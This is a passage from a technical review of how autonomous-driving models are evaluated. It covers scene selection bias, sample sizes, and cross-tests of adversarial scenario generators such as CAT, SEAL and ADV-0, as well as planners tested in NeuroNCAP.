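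One of the standard's examples converts such a limit into a driving distance, assuming that harmful events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A fleet would then have to drive about three times the allowed average distance between events, without a single event, to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. For Waymo's human benchmark of 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, that is about 13 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues note that the distances become impractical for highly automated vehicles. But a list of test scenarios can't entirely replace this driving, because it doesn't show how often a vehicle will meet a hazard missing from the list.

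### Choosing scenes because the baseline failed

Testing a retrained model only on scenes where the original model crashed exaggerates the improvement, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the original model crashes in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and the team uses those 100 as its test set. The retrained model also crashes in 100 of the 1,000, but only 50 of them are the same scenes. Crashes on the test set fall from 100 to 50, but the total across all 1,000 scenes is unchanged because the retrained model crashes in 50 scenes that the original model handled.

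Chance makes the problem worse. If a simulator varies from run to run and the original model has a 10 percent chance of crashing in each of the 1,000 scenes, it will crash in about 100 of them on the first run and in only about 10 of those 100 on a second run. The team would see a 90 percent reduction in crashes without having changed the model.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) describes Test14-hard as a set of nuPlan scenes filtered for failures of the planner PDM-Closed. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a traditional planner that compares a grid of possible paths scored 2.8 points below PDM-Closed on Val14, a set of more ordinary scenes. On Test14-hard, it scored 79.3, higher than PDM-Closed, which scores about 75.2 judging by the margin in *RAD-LAD*. The comparison isn't exact because the other cars replayed their recorded paths in the Val14 test but reacted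 to the ego vehicle in the Test14-hard test.

Some of the advantage that other planners show over PDM-Closed on selected hard scenes is real. *RAD-LAD* presents a rule-based planner, RAD, that scored 80.5 on Test14-hard, largely because it can change lanes and plan a new route, which PDM-Closed can't do. RAD also beat PDM-Closed on Val14, where the choice of scenes didn't favour it, and this makes the evidence for RAD much stronger than it would be if RAD had won only on the selected scenes.

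Ruan and colleagues' result also involves selection, because for each route they trained ScenePilot against the original driver for 3,000 episodes and kept the ten most dangerous. But judging by the published averages, two other drivers that played no part in this selection crashed in about 87 percent of ScenePilot's scenes, so scenes that were hard only for the original driver can't explain most of the fall to 7.2 percent. However, all three drivers receive the same four numbers as input, so they may share weaknesses.

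Ruan and colleagues made a second kind of selection after training. They tested versions of each fine-tuned driver saved every 50 rounds and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30 percent of the route. Choosing this way biases the reported collision rate downward. If nine versions each had a true collision rate of 10 percent and their results on 40 scenes varied independently, the lowest measured rate would average about 3.6 percent. The actual bias is probably smaller, because results from versions of one driver on the same scenes are partly correlated. Choosing the version on one set of scenes and reporting its result on another would remove the bias.

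A similar remedy applies to the choice of test scenes. A team can use one model's failures to find hard scenes, then use those scenes to compare two other models that did not influence the selection. It can also add a random sample of scenes that the original model handled, which would reveal new crashes.

### How many scenes a comparison needs

Even without any selection, a small test can miss a real improvement. Suppose the true crash rates before and after remediation are 10.0 and 8.6 percent, a relative fall of 14 percent like the one for MTR in the SafeShift experiment. If each model faces its own random set of scenes, the number of scenes needed per model is roughly

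n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two crash rates. The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1686 / 0.000196, or roughly 6,700 scenes per model. With half as many scenes, the test would miss the improvement about half the time.

SafeShift's test set of about 35,000 scenes is large enough to detect modest differences between models, but closed-loop tests are often far smaller. The main evaluation set in *SEAL* comes from 100 recorded scenes. With 100 scenes per model and crash rates near 35 percent, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. It would usually find no significant difference even if a remedy cut crashes from 35 to 25 percent, which would be a valuable improvement. Finding no significant gain in 100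 scenes is therefore weak evidence that a gain failed to transfer.

#### Comparing models on the same scenes

Running both models on the same scenes can reduce the number needed, because only scenes where exactly one model crashes help to tell them apart. Suppose that both models crash in 7.0 percent of scenes, only the original crashes in a further 3.0 percent, and only the retrained one in 1.6 percent. The overall crash rates are still 10.0 and 8.6 percent, but about 1,800 scenes are now enough. If the two models' crashes were unrelated, the test would again need about 6,700 scenes, even with both models running on the same ones.

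Suppose the original and retrained models are tested on the same 100 scenes, and the original crashes in 35 and the retrained one in 23. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. But if both models crashed in 21 of the scenes, the original crashed alone in 14 and the retrained one alone in only 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Readers can't calculate this from the two crash rates, so a study needs to publish the number of scenes in which each model crashed alone.

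Fail2Drive uses similar reasoning but pairs two versions of a route instead of two models. Gerstenecker and colleagues compare the two versions, so differences between locations largely cancel out. The 100 pairs are enough to show that a strong model performs much worse on the changed routes. They are less useful for ranking models with similar drops in performance, and each of the 17 classes has only about six pairs. The complete failure at the wall is striking, but it comes from just five versions of the scene.

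#### Why more training seeds don't replace more scenes

Many studies train a model several times with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. Suppose five copies crash in 34, 35, 35, 35 and 36 of the same 100 scenes. The standard deviation is under one point, so the result hardly depends on the seed. But the 100 scenes are also a sample, and at a crash rate of 35 percent, sampling them gives a standard error of 4.8 points, however many copies are trained. A different 100 scenes from the same source could easily move all five results to around 30 or 40.

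Comparing two models on the same scenes removes the part of this error that affects both equally, but the sample may still contain unusually many scenes that suit the remedy. To account for that uncertainty, researchers can repeatedly resample the test scenes, repeating some and leaving others out, and recalculate the difference each time. When several scenes come from the same place or recording, researchers should resample them as a group. For example, Ceresini and colleagues' 100 unfamiliar episodes consist of ten starts at each of ten locations. A difficult junction could affect all ten of its episodes, so for a question about new places, the test is closer to ten independent observations than to 100.

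## Drivers trained against one scenario generator and tested on others

Reinforcement-learning drivers provide some of the most direct evidence on transfer because researchers can easily swap one scenario generator for another in a simulator. *KING* (2022) was an early test, although its driver learned by imitation. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues altered simulated traffic to cause collisions, had a rule-based expert drive the altered scenes safely, and fine-tuned the driver on the expert's solutions. The driver then collided less often in both new KING scenes and hand-written scenarios. Later studies used several generators and seem to disagree about how well one popular method, CAT, prepares a driver for hazards from other generators.

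### The training loop

Most of these studies follow a loop that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, built around 500 recorded Waymo scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing. Each scene lasts nine seconds and contains a vehicle that the dataset marks as interacting with the ego vehicle. That vehicle becomes the attacker, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a recorded scene at random and keep its first second.
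2. Use the trajectory predictor DenseTNT to propose 32 paths that the attacker might take over the next eight seconds.
3. Compare each path with the ego vehicle's five most recent drives through the same scene, and choose the path most likely to cause a collision.
4. Let the ego vehicle drive through the altered scene and learn from the reward it earns.
5. Store the new drive and move on to another scene.

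The attacks change as the driver improves, because step 3 always uses recent drives. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained another driver on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded human's path. On new CAT attacks, the crash rate was 43.3 percent for a driver trained on unaltered scenes, 37.0 percent for the one trained on prepared attacks and 28.2 percent for the one trained with the full loop. On unaltered recordings, the rates were 19.9, 17.2 and 13.4 percent, in the same order. On those recordings, the driver trained with the full loop got about as far along its route as the one trained without attacks.

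### What each generator looks for

CAT gives each candidate path a score:

score = p × Σ wⱼ × 0.99^kⱼ

Here p is DenseTNT's probability for the path, and wⱼ is the weight of the ego vehicle's stored drive j, based on how likely the driver was to choose those actions. The exponent kⱼ is the time step, in tenths of a second, at which the outlines of the two vehicles first overlap. A drive with no overlap adds nothing to the score. Suppose the five drives have equal weights of 0.2. A path with a 5 percent probability that hits the ego vehicle in all five drives after two seconds scores 0.05 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.041. A path with a 20 percent probability that hits it in only one drive, after six seconds, scores 0.022. CAT picks the first path, although it is less likely, because it leads to a collision in more of the drives.

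A path that forces an emergency stop without contact earns nothing under this formula. Stoler and colleagues designed SEAL to value such paths as well, using two scores between 0 and 1:

closeness = exp(−d / 8)

disruption = 1 − exp(−D / 8)

The distance d is the smallest gap between the two vehicles' positions, in metres. D is how far the ego vehicle's position shifts from one run to the next, summed over all time steps. A small neural network predicts both scores for each candidate path, and SEAL picks the path with the highest total. The disruption score approaches its ceiling quickly. If the ego vehicle shifts by an average of half a metre over 80 time steps, D is 40 and the score is 0.993. SEAL therefore chooses among paths that disrupt the ego vehicle at least that much almost entirely by how close the two vehicles get.

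SEAL's attacker follows the chosen path until shortly before the moment of greatest risk. A learned policy that reacts to the ego vehicle then takes over, drawing on manoeuvres from simulated drives that ended in a collision or near miss.

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced these scores with a measure of similarity to unsafe behaviour. They trained a network to place similar driving behaviour close together, using Waymo scenes labelled safe, neutral or unsafe, then refined it with 385 vehicle paths reconstructed from surveillance videos of about 144 crashes. RCG keeps the six candidate paths that come closest to the ego vehicle's past drives and picks the one most like known unsafe behaviour. Because RCG only chooses the path, it can work inside either CAT or SEAL.

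ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, chooses adversarial paths to lower the driver's total reward, not only to cause collisions. It estimates the reward the driver would get against each path, which includes progress, a bonus of 10 for arriving, and a penalty of 10 for crashing or leaving the road. An attack can therefore succeed by blocking the driver or forcing it off the road. In a test with 20 scenes, choosing paths for collisions alone made the driver crash in 57 percent of runs and fail in another way in 8 percent. When paths were chosen by estimated reward, the driver crashed in 51 percent of runs and failed in another way in 21 percent.

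ADV-0 also retrains the path predictor during the training loop. It compares pairs of candidate paths and raises the probability of the one that leaves the driver with less reward, so the attacks change as the driver changes. In a comparison using one learning algorithm, TD3, drivers trained this way crashed in 25.5 percent of runs. When the predictor was retrained only once, against the initial driver, the rate was 37.8 percent, higher than the 34.4 percent for drivers trained without attacks.

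### Five tests for drivers trained with SEAL and CAT

Stoler and colleagues trained four versions of one kind of driver, one on unaltered scenes and one each against GOOSE, CAT and SEAL. They tested each version against attacks from all three generators and on two sets of unaltered recordings. One set, the hard recordings, contains 100 scenes in which both interacting road users have SafeShift scores in the top fifth of the dataset. Each entry below gives the median rates of success, crashing and leaving the road, in that order, over four training seeds. Because they are medians, the three rates may not add up to 1.

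| Test scenes | No attacks in training | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 0.41 / 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.27 |
| CAT attacks | 0.32 / 0.46 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.32 / 0.24 |
| SEAL attacks | 0.33 / 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.36 / 0.25 |
| Ordinary recordings | 0.48 / 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.15 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.15 / 0.27 |
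| Hard recordings | 0.28 / 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.29 / 0.33 |

CAT training lowered the crash rate by 30 percent on CAT's own attacks, and by 27 to 32 percent on GOOSE attacks, SEAL attacks and ordinary recordings. Measured by crashes alone, the gain transferred almost completely to those three tests. There was no gain on the hard recordings, where the crash rate stayed at 0.38.

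The driver trained with CAT also left the road much more often. Against CAT attacks, its crash rate fell by 14 points, but its off-road rate rose by 18 points and its success rate stayed at 0.32. On the hard recordings, its success rate fell from 0.28 to 0.24. Measured by crashes alone, the driver improved greatly in four of the five tests, but its success rate rose in only one of them, by two points.

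SEAL training reduced crashes by about as much as CAT in the first four tests, with little change in how often the driver left the road. It was the only training method that reduced crashes on the hard recordings, where its success rate was 0.38. Stoler and colleagues report that SEAL raised success by an average of 21.5 percent over the best alternative in each test. The best alternative was the driver trained without attacks in three of the five tests, and that driver tied with CAT for best alternative in a fourth. GOOSE training lowered success in every test.

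The result on the hard recordings is the most relevant to transfer. The SEAL-trained driver's crash rate there was nine percentage points lower than that of the driver trained without attacks, but with only 100 scenes, that difference could be due to chance. Counting the scenes where only one of the two drivers crashed could provide stronger evidence.

That kind of comparison is harder on generated scenes because the generators tailor their attacks to the driver under test. CAT and SEAL choose attack paths based on that driver's earlier runs, so two drivers tested against CAT may meet different attacks in the same recorded scene. A driver that drifts out of its lane early could face a milder attack, because its earlier runs predict its position less well.

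All of these drivers are also weak. The best one succeeded in 59 percent of ordinary scenes, while the recorded human drivers' paths succeeded in all of them. Training could help these drivers against every generator by correcting basic mistakes. The same training might transfer less in a driver that already handles ordinary traffic well.

### Replacing the objective with similarity to unsafe behaviour

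RCG's developers repeated these tests and added attacks from their own versions of CAT and SEAL, for seven settings in total. They report means over four seeds instead of medians:

| Training | Success, ordinary recordings | Success, hard recordings | Success, all seven | Crash, all seven | Off road, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 49.8% | 29.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 29.5% | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
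| CAT with RCG | 52.2% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 55.5% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

CAT no longer looks harmful on the hard recordings, where its mean success rate is half a point higher than that of the driver trained without attacks. But the standard deviation across CAT's four seeds is 10.7 points there, so one unusual seed could explain why this result differs from the earlier one. CAT's average crash rate is much lower than that of the driver trained without attacks, and its success rate is nearly the same.

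Stoler and colleagues report that RCG raised success by an average of 9.2 percent. Most of the gain came from drivers leaving the road less often, while crash rates barely changed. The gain extended beyond RCG's own attacks. For example, adding RCG to CAT's training raised success against GOOSE attacks from 36.8 to 41.2 percent. On the hard recordings, adding RCG raised CAT's success from 29.5 to 33.2 percent but left SEAL's at 36.5 percent.

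The hard recordings are not an independent test of RCG, because RCG's labels come from the same SafeShift score used to select those recordings. Behaviour is labelled unsafe if the recorded path scores well above an imagined path on which the road user carries on passively. The two selections should overlap only in part, because the labels depend on the difference between two scores, while the test scenes have high scores overall.

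The crash videos seem to help. SEAL with RCG had an average success rate of 42.8 percent with them and 38.4 percent without them. Only RCG's training data changed, while the simulator and driver stayed the same. But these figures are averages across the seven tests, so they don't show whether the videos helped on the hard recordings.

### Six learning algorithms in five environments

ADV-0's developers ran a broader set of cross-tests. They trained drivers with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using five seeds for each, and tested them on 100 held-out scenes. Besides CAT and ADV-0, they used a hand-written generator that bends another vehicle's path across the ego vehicle's. They also tested on attacks from SAGE, the generator described in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025). SAGE retrains two copies of a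 path predictor, one mainly for aggressive driving and one mainly for realistic driving, then blends their parameters to set how aggressive the attacker is.

The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how much lower each crash rate is than the rate for drivers trained on unaltered recordings.

| Test scenes | No attacks in training | Hand-written | CAT | ADV-0 | Fall with CAT | Fall with ADV-0 |
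|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.159 | 12% | 24% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.289 | 11% | 23% |
| CAT attacks | 0.368 | 0.311 | 0.313 | 0.271 | 15% | 26% |
| SAGE attacks | 0.339 | 0.312 | 0.307 | 0.263 | 9% | 22% |
| Hand-written attacks | 0.310 | 0.279 | 0.261 | 0.217 | 16% | 30% |

Training with CAT reduced crashes by 9 to 16 percent, and training with ADV-0 reduced them by 22 to 30 percent. CAT's largest reduction was against the hand-written attacks, not its own. Drivers trained on hand-written attacks had 10 percent fewer crashes against those attacks and about 15 percent fewer against CAT's. These averages don't support the paper's claim that earlier methods do well against their own attacks but "degrade when applied to unseen adversarial distributions". Drivers trained with CAT crashed more often against ADV-0 attacks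 than against CAT attacks, but so did drivers trained without attacks, so the ADV-0 attacks may just be harder.

ADV-0 also shows no special advantage against its own attacks, where its 23 percent reduction is near the bottom of its range. Those attacks appear to come from the version of ADV-0 without predictor retraining, because the rewards match that version's in a separate comparison. Against the retrained attacker, the fully trained drivers' average reward fell from 44.6 to 43.5. ADV-0's guarantee about real traffic has little practical value, so the case for transfer depends on tests like these.

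The learning algorithm affects how much of CAT's gain transfers. With TD3, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, CAT reduced crashes by 25 percent on its own attacks and 24 percent on unaltered recordings, but by only 12 to 16 percent on the other generators' attacks. With SAC, another common algorithm, CAT reduced crashes by 7 percent on its own attacks and 22 percent on the hand-written attacks. With one of the six algorithms, CAT training slightly raised the crash rate on unaltered recordings and hand-written attacks.

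In their SAGE experiments, Nie and colleagues found that each older training method reduced crashes most on its own kind of attack. CAT training lowered the crash rate from 0.454 to 0.298 on CAT attacks (34 percent), but only from 0.461 to 0.389 on hand-written attacks and from 0.44 to 0.37 on SAGE attacks (about 16 percent each). Drivers trained on hand-written attacks crashed 36 percent less often on those attacks and about 24 percent less often on the other two kinds. SAGE training reduced crashes by 28 to 32 percent on all three.

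So the claim that older methods degrade fits the SAGE experiments and the TD3 results better than it fits ADV-0's averages. Even in the SAGE experiments, about half of CAT's reduction carried over to the other attacks.

ADV-0 also fine-tuned two trajectory planners, PlanTF and SMART, which had learned to drive by imitation. Against attacks from the four generators, PlanTF's crash rate fell by 25 to 30 percent and SMART's by 21 to 28 percent. On unaltered recordings, both crash rates fell by only about 10 percent. The improvement therefore carried over well from one generator to another but much less well to ordinary traffic.

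### Recorded scenes chosen by other rules

The ADV-0 paper reports a test on real hazards, selected from 500 further Waymo scenes by four rules. Two rules selected scenes with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds or a post-encroachment time below 1 second. A third selected hard dynamics, meaning braking above 4 m/s² or jerk above 4 m/s³, and the fourth selected the two rarest of ten groups of traffic movements. Selecting scenes by these rules is closer to using a different scoring scheme than switching to another generator is, although some of the rules use quantities that also feed into the SafeShift score.

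The main outcome is the near-miss rate, the share of drives with no collision but with a time to collision below 1 second or a gap below 0.5 metres. The scene counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The rates come from tests in which traffic reacted to the ego vehicle.

| Rule | Scenes | No attacks in training | Hand-written | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 37 | 94% | 82% | 82% | 65% |
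| Post-encroachment time | 17 | 97% | 85% | 92% | 75% |
| Hard dynamics | 16 | 85% | 63% | 85% | 55% |
| Rare movements | 26 | 82% | 68% | 73% | 59% |

ADV-0 reduced near misses by 23 to 35 percent in all four categories. CAT reduced them by 13 percent in scenes with a short time to collision, 10 percent in scenes with rare movements and 5 percent in scenes with a short post-encroachment time, but had no effect in scenes with hard dynamics. Hand-written attacks, which did slightly worse than CAT on average in the generator tests, matched CAT in one category here and beat it in the other three. A method's ranking against generated attacks may therefore be a poor guide to its ranking on recorded hazards.

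The near-miss rate is a seriously flawed measure of safety because it doesn't count crashes, so a driver that turned ten near misses into ten crashes would improve its rate. The results don't include crash rates for these scenes. But the average minimum time to collision supports ADV-0, at 0.99 seconds compared with 0.83 for CAT and 0.59 for drivers trained without attacks.

CAT's results look better when measured by the share of time in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 6 m/s². CAT reduced this share by 21 to 56 percent, depending on the category, and ADV-0 reduced it by 37 to 72 percent. The paper also describes this measure as how often the driver violates a safe-distance rule, so its exact meaning is uncertain.

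A rate near 60 percent measured on only 16 scenes has a standard error of about 12 points, so CAT's hard-dynamics result could easily be due to chance in which scenes qualified. ADV-0's lead over drivers trained without attacks is more credible because it appears in all four categories.

### Why the studies differ over CAT

This table collects the fall in crash rate that CAT training produced in each study, compared with training on unaltered recordings:

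| Test scenes | CAT's study | SEAL's study | SAGE's study | ADV-0's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT attacks | 35% | 30% | 34% | 15% |
| Ordinary recordings | 32% | 29% | – | 12% |
| GOOSE attacks | – | 27% | – | – |
| SEAL attacks | – | 32% | – | – |
| SAGE attacks | – | – | 16% | 9% |
| ADV-0 attacks | – | – | – | 11% |
| Hand-written attacks | – | – | 16% | 16% |
| SafeShift-hard recordings | – | 0% | – | – |

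The results of the SEAL and ADV-0 studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that drivers trained with CAT crashed less against generators not used in their training. The benefit was smaller on hazardous recordings in both studies. Crashes did not fall on SEAL's hard scenes, and near misses fell by zero to 13 percent on ADV-0's recordings. Neither result is precise, but together they suggest that success against several generators doesn't guarantee success on recorded hazards.

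The studies differ more on whether fewer crashes meant better driving. In SEAL's tests, the combined crash and off-road rate for CAT's drivers was about the same as for drivers trained without attacks, or slightly higher. In ADV-0's tests, CAT's drivers got further along their routes in all five environments, and their cost, a measure that counts safety violations, was 5 to 10 percent lower.

The reward may explain part of this difference. ADV-0's reward penalizes leaving the road as heavily as crashing, while the basic formula in the original CAT study penalizes only collisions. A driver that faces little penalty for leaving the road can learn to escape an attacker that way. The drivers also differ in design. SEAL's build on a library of short manoeuvres, while ADV-0's choose steering and acceleration directly.

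Overly aggressive attacks could also contribute. If no manoeuvre avoids the attacker, the driver is penalised whatever it does and learns nothing about which response was better. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenes can make a driver excessively cautious or make training collapse. In its method, AlignADV, a rule-based expert first drives each altered scene. The generator then learns to prefer attacks that the expert survives while completing enough of its route.

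AlignADV also adjusts which scenes the driver practises. Periodically during training, it records the driver's actions in a fixed set of test situations. A neural network uses this record, which Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, and information about a scene to predict the driver's chance of success in that scene. AlignADV then selects scenes with a low predicted chance more often. Mei and colleagues report that this reduced the number of training steps by up to 40.6 percent and lowered collision rates in both normal and adversarial traffic.

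The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scene can be solved. It knows where every other vehicle will go, so it may survive an attack that no driver without that knowledge could anticipate. It also follows fixed rules, so it may crash in a scene that another driver could handle. Removing impossible attacks might still make drivers less likely to learn bad escapes, but it doesn't make the attacks more varied. AlignADV still selects among the remaining paths by how likely they are to cause a collision, much as CAT does.

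### How independent the generators are

Most of the generators in these tests share a path predictor:

| Generator | Source of the attacker's path | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | DenseTNT | Overlap with the ego vehicle's past drives |
| SEAL | DenseTNT, then a reactive policy | Predicted closeness and disruption |
| RCG | DenseTNT | Similarity to unsafe behaviour |
| SAGE | Retrained DenseTNT | A balance of aggression and realism |
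| ADV-0 | Retrained DenseTNT | Low estimated reward for the ego vehicle |
| GOOSE | A learned change to the recorded path | Collisions within physical limits |
| Hand-written | A curve across the ego vehicle's path | Fixed rules |

If CAT, SEAL and RCG alter the same vehicle in the same scene, they choose from much the same list of 32 paths. GOOSE and the hand-written generator are therefore better tests of whether CAT's gains transfer.

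CAT's gains persisted in those tests. In SEAL's study, CAT reduced crashes by 27 percent against GOOSE, close to the 30 and 32 percent reductions against the two generators that use DenseTNT. In ADV-0's study, CAT's largest reduction was against hand-written attacks. In the SAGE experiments, CAT did equally well against hand-written attacks and SAGE, even though SAGE starts from DenseTNT. Familiarity with DenseTNT's predicted paths therefore can't explain most of the transfer.

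The generators have other things in common. SEAL's study used the same 500 base scenes as CAT's, and ADV-0's also used 500 Waymo scenes, split 400 to 100 as in the earlier protocols. The attacker is always a single vehicle in MetaDrive, and the ego vehicle detects it with simulated laser readings. Zhang and colleagues note that their attackers don't include pedestrians or cyclists. A driver could do well in all these tests by learning to keep away from one misbehaving car on familiar kinds of road. Five environments this similar provide much less evidence than five tests with separate scenes and simulators.

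The same generator can be much harder in one study than in another. CAT caused a crash in 69 percent of scenes against a pretrained reinforcement-learning driver in its original study, but in only 37 percent in ADV-0's study and 30 percent in SAGE's. The studies used different drivers, so their crash rates wouldn't necessarily match, but testing on CAT clearly doesn't mean testing at a fixed level of difficulty.

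Two overlapping groups of researchers ran nearly all of the cross-tests, one behind SafeShift, SEAL and RCG, and the other behind SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV. In each comparison, the group's newest method performed best overall. The ADV-0 paper used SAGE to generate test attacks but left it out as a training method, because SAGE has its own schedule of increasing difficulty. It included SEAL only in a comparison of generators. SEAL and ADV-0 had the strongest results on hazardous recordings, but each was tested on its own group's scenes, with different drivers and measures of safety.

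## Camera-based planners tested in a separate simulator

The drivers in those cross-tests trained and drove in the same simulator, MetaDrive. Researchers can train camera-based planners on images from one renderer and test them on images from another, so a planner can't do well just by learning one simulator's quirks. Two studies from late 2026 did this with the NeuroNCAP benchmark.

### Staged collisions on real streets

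Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) based their *NeuroNCAP* benchmark on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars for European buyers. They chose 14 recorded drives from the validation split of nuScenes and trained a neural renderer on each to produce camera images from positions the original car never occupied. They then removed all moving road users from each scene and put one vehicle back, on a collision course with the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, the two collide after about four seconds.

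The benchmark has three types of threat:

- A stationary vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner can brake or steer around it.
- In a frontal threat, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the planner has to steer.
- In a side threat, a vehicle crosses from the left or right. The planner can brake or pass ahead of it.

Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the threat's position, heading and speed. The collision rate is the share of runs that end in a collision, and the overall rate gives the three types equal weight. A second measure, the NeuroNCAP score, gives 5 points for avoiding the collision and otherwise

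4 × (1 − impact speed / reference speed), with a minimum of 0.

The reference speed is the impact speed if the planner does nothing. Halving it therefore earns 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD, a widely used camera-based planner, and found that it collided in 88.6 percent of runs when it followed its original planned paths. UniAD normally corrects these paths to steer away from where it predicts other vehicles will be, which lowered the rate to 68.7 percent. A crude rule that brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead did about as well, at 69.9 percent. The rule avoided most stationary vehicles but none of the frontal or side threats. It used UniAD's own detections, so UniAD was usually detecting the stationary vehicles it hit.

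The benchmark covers a narrow range of dangerous scenarios. It has no pedestrians, because the renderer can't handle bodies that change shape, and the threatening vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does.

### The same training scenes for two planners

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) generated dangerous scenes from ordinary nuScenes recordings, retrained planners on them, and tested the planners in NeuroNCAP. Their method rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, picks a point on the ego vehicle's future path, and searches for a drivable route that brings another vehicle there at the same moment. It also calculates a safe response for the planner to learn, which may be to brake or to swerve and rejoin the route.

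They obtained 188 usable scenarios from 53 source scenes. They fine-tuned UniAD and a second planner, SparseDrive, on 100 of these mixed with 100 ordinary nuScenes scenes, keeping both planners' image-processing layers fixed. They held out 20 scenarios from other source scenes for testing. The held-out test is open-loop and measures how far the planned path is from the calculated safe path after three seconds. The NeuroNCAP test is closed-loop, with 2,000 runs per model.

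| Measure | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios, error at 3 s | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
| Held-out scenarios, collisions at 3 s | 9.64% | 3.63% | 10.82% | 7.69% |
| NeuroNCAP collisions, overall | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| Frontal | 90.2% | 94.0% | 69.0% | 50.6% |
| Stationary | 33.1% | 23.1% | 56.3% | 19.7% |
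| Side | 76.8% | 78.4% | 32.8% | 14.4% |

UniAD's open-loop error fell by 88 percent on the held-out scenarios, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP hardly changed. SparseDrive's open-loop error rose, yet its NeuroNCAP collision rate fell by almost half. The change in open-loop error therefore did not predict which planner would improve more in NeuroNCAP.

UniAD's large initial error probably had little to do with evasive driving. Its planned position was already 7.18 metres off after one second. Even braking at 8 m/s² changes a car's position by only 4 metres in that time, so a failure to brake or swerve can't explain an error that large. Something else about the generated scenes, perhaps the speed information or the data format, may have caused the error. Fine-tuning reduced UniAD's three-second error to 1.99 metres, about the same as SparseDrive's before fine-tuning.

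SparseDrive's improvement came with worse performance in ordinary driving. On the standard nuScenes validation set, its three-second error rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.23 to 0.34 percent. UniAD's results on that set stayed about the same.

#### The manoeuvre vocabulary

SparseDrive builds its plans from a fixed set of template paths called anchors, with six for each driving instruction (turn left, go straight or turn right). Theocharous and colleagues grouped the swerves in their generated scenarios into typical shapes and added three new anchors per instruction, for a total of 27. UniAD has no anchors, so they could change only its network weights.

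They suggest that the new anchors gave SparseDrive ready-made evasive manoeuvres, which made the training easier to use, but they did not test this hypothesis. Their one ablation added the anchors without any fine-tuning, and the collision rate rose from 52.7 to 57.0 percent, so the anchors don't help without the training. They did not fine-tune the original 18-anchor planner on the same scenes, which would have shown whether the training helps without the anchors.

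UniAD's correction step is another possible explanation. UniAD's initial collision rate in this study is close to the 68.7 percent that Ljungbergh and colleagues measured with the step on, so the step may have been on here too. If so, it may have changed the retrained planner's paths enough to hide some of what the planner had learned.

### How separate the benchmark is

NeuroNCAP and CriticalScenes use different renderers and different procedures for setting up threats, so this is a cross-scheme test. But both alter nuScenes recordings, so the cities and camera positions are the same. Both also use a single threatening vehicle, and the crossing, head-on and stationary threats in CriticalScenes resemble NeuroNCAP's three types. The two papers share a co-author, Holger Caesar. SparseDrive's result is therefore good evidence of transfer between renderers and between two ways of staging similar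 conflicts, but little evidence of transfer to other kinds of hazard.

Some training and test scenarios may also come from the same nuScenes scenes. NeuroNCAP's 14 drives are from the validation split. Theocharous and colleagues use 39 of their 53 scenes for the 100 training scenarios, but don't say which split the 53 come from. If the 39 were drawn at random from the 850 publicly annotated nuScenes scenes, they would include fewer than one of NeuroNCAP's 14 on average. If they all came from the validation split, the average would be between three and four. Even in a shared scene, the planner would have trained against a different vehicle on a different path, so overlap probably explains little of a gain this large.

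A more serious problem is how Theocharous and colleagues chose which version of SparseDrive to report. They fine-tuned it for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Closed-loop performance peaked after the second epoch and then got worse, so they used the second-epoch version for all their results. They describe no closed-loop test other than NeuroNCAP, which suggests that they used NeuroNCAP itself to choose the version. Picking the best of five versions is unlikely to explain a fall of 24.5 percentage points. But a team without access to NeuroNCAP wouldn't have known to stop after two epochs and might have got a smaller gain.

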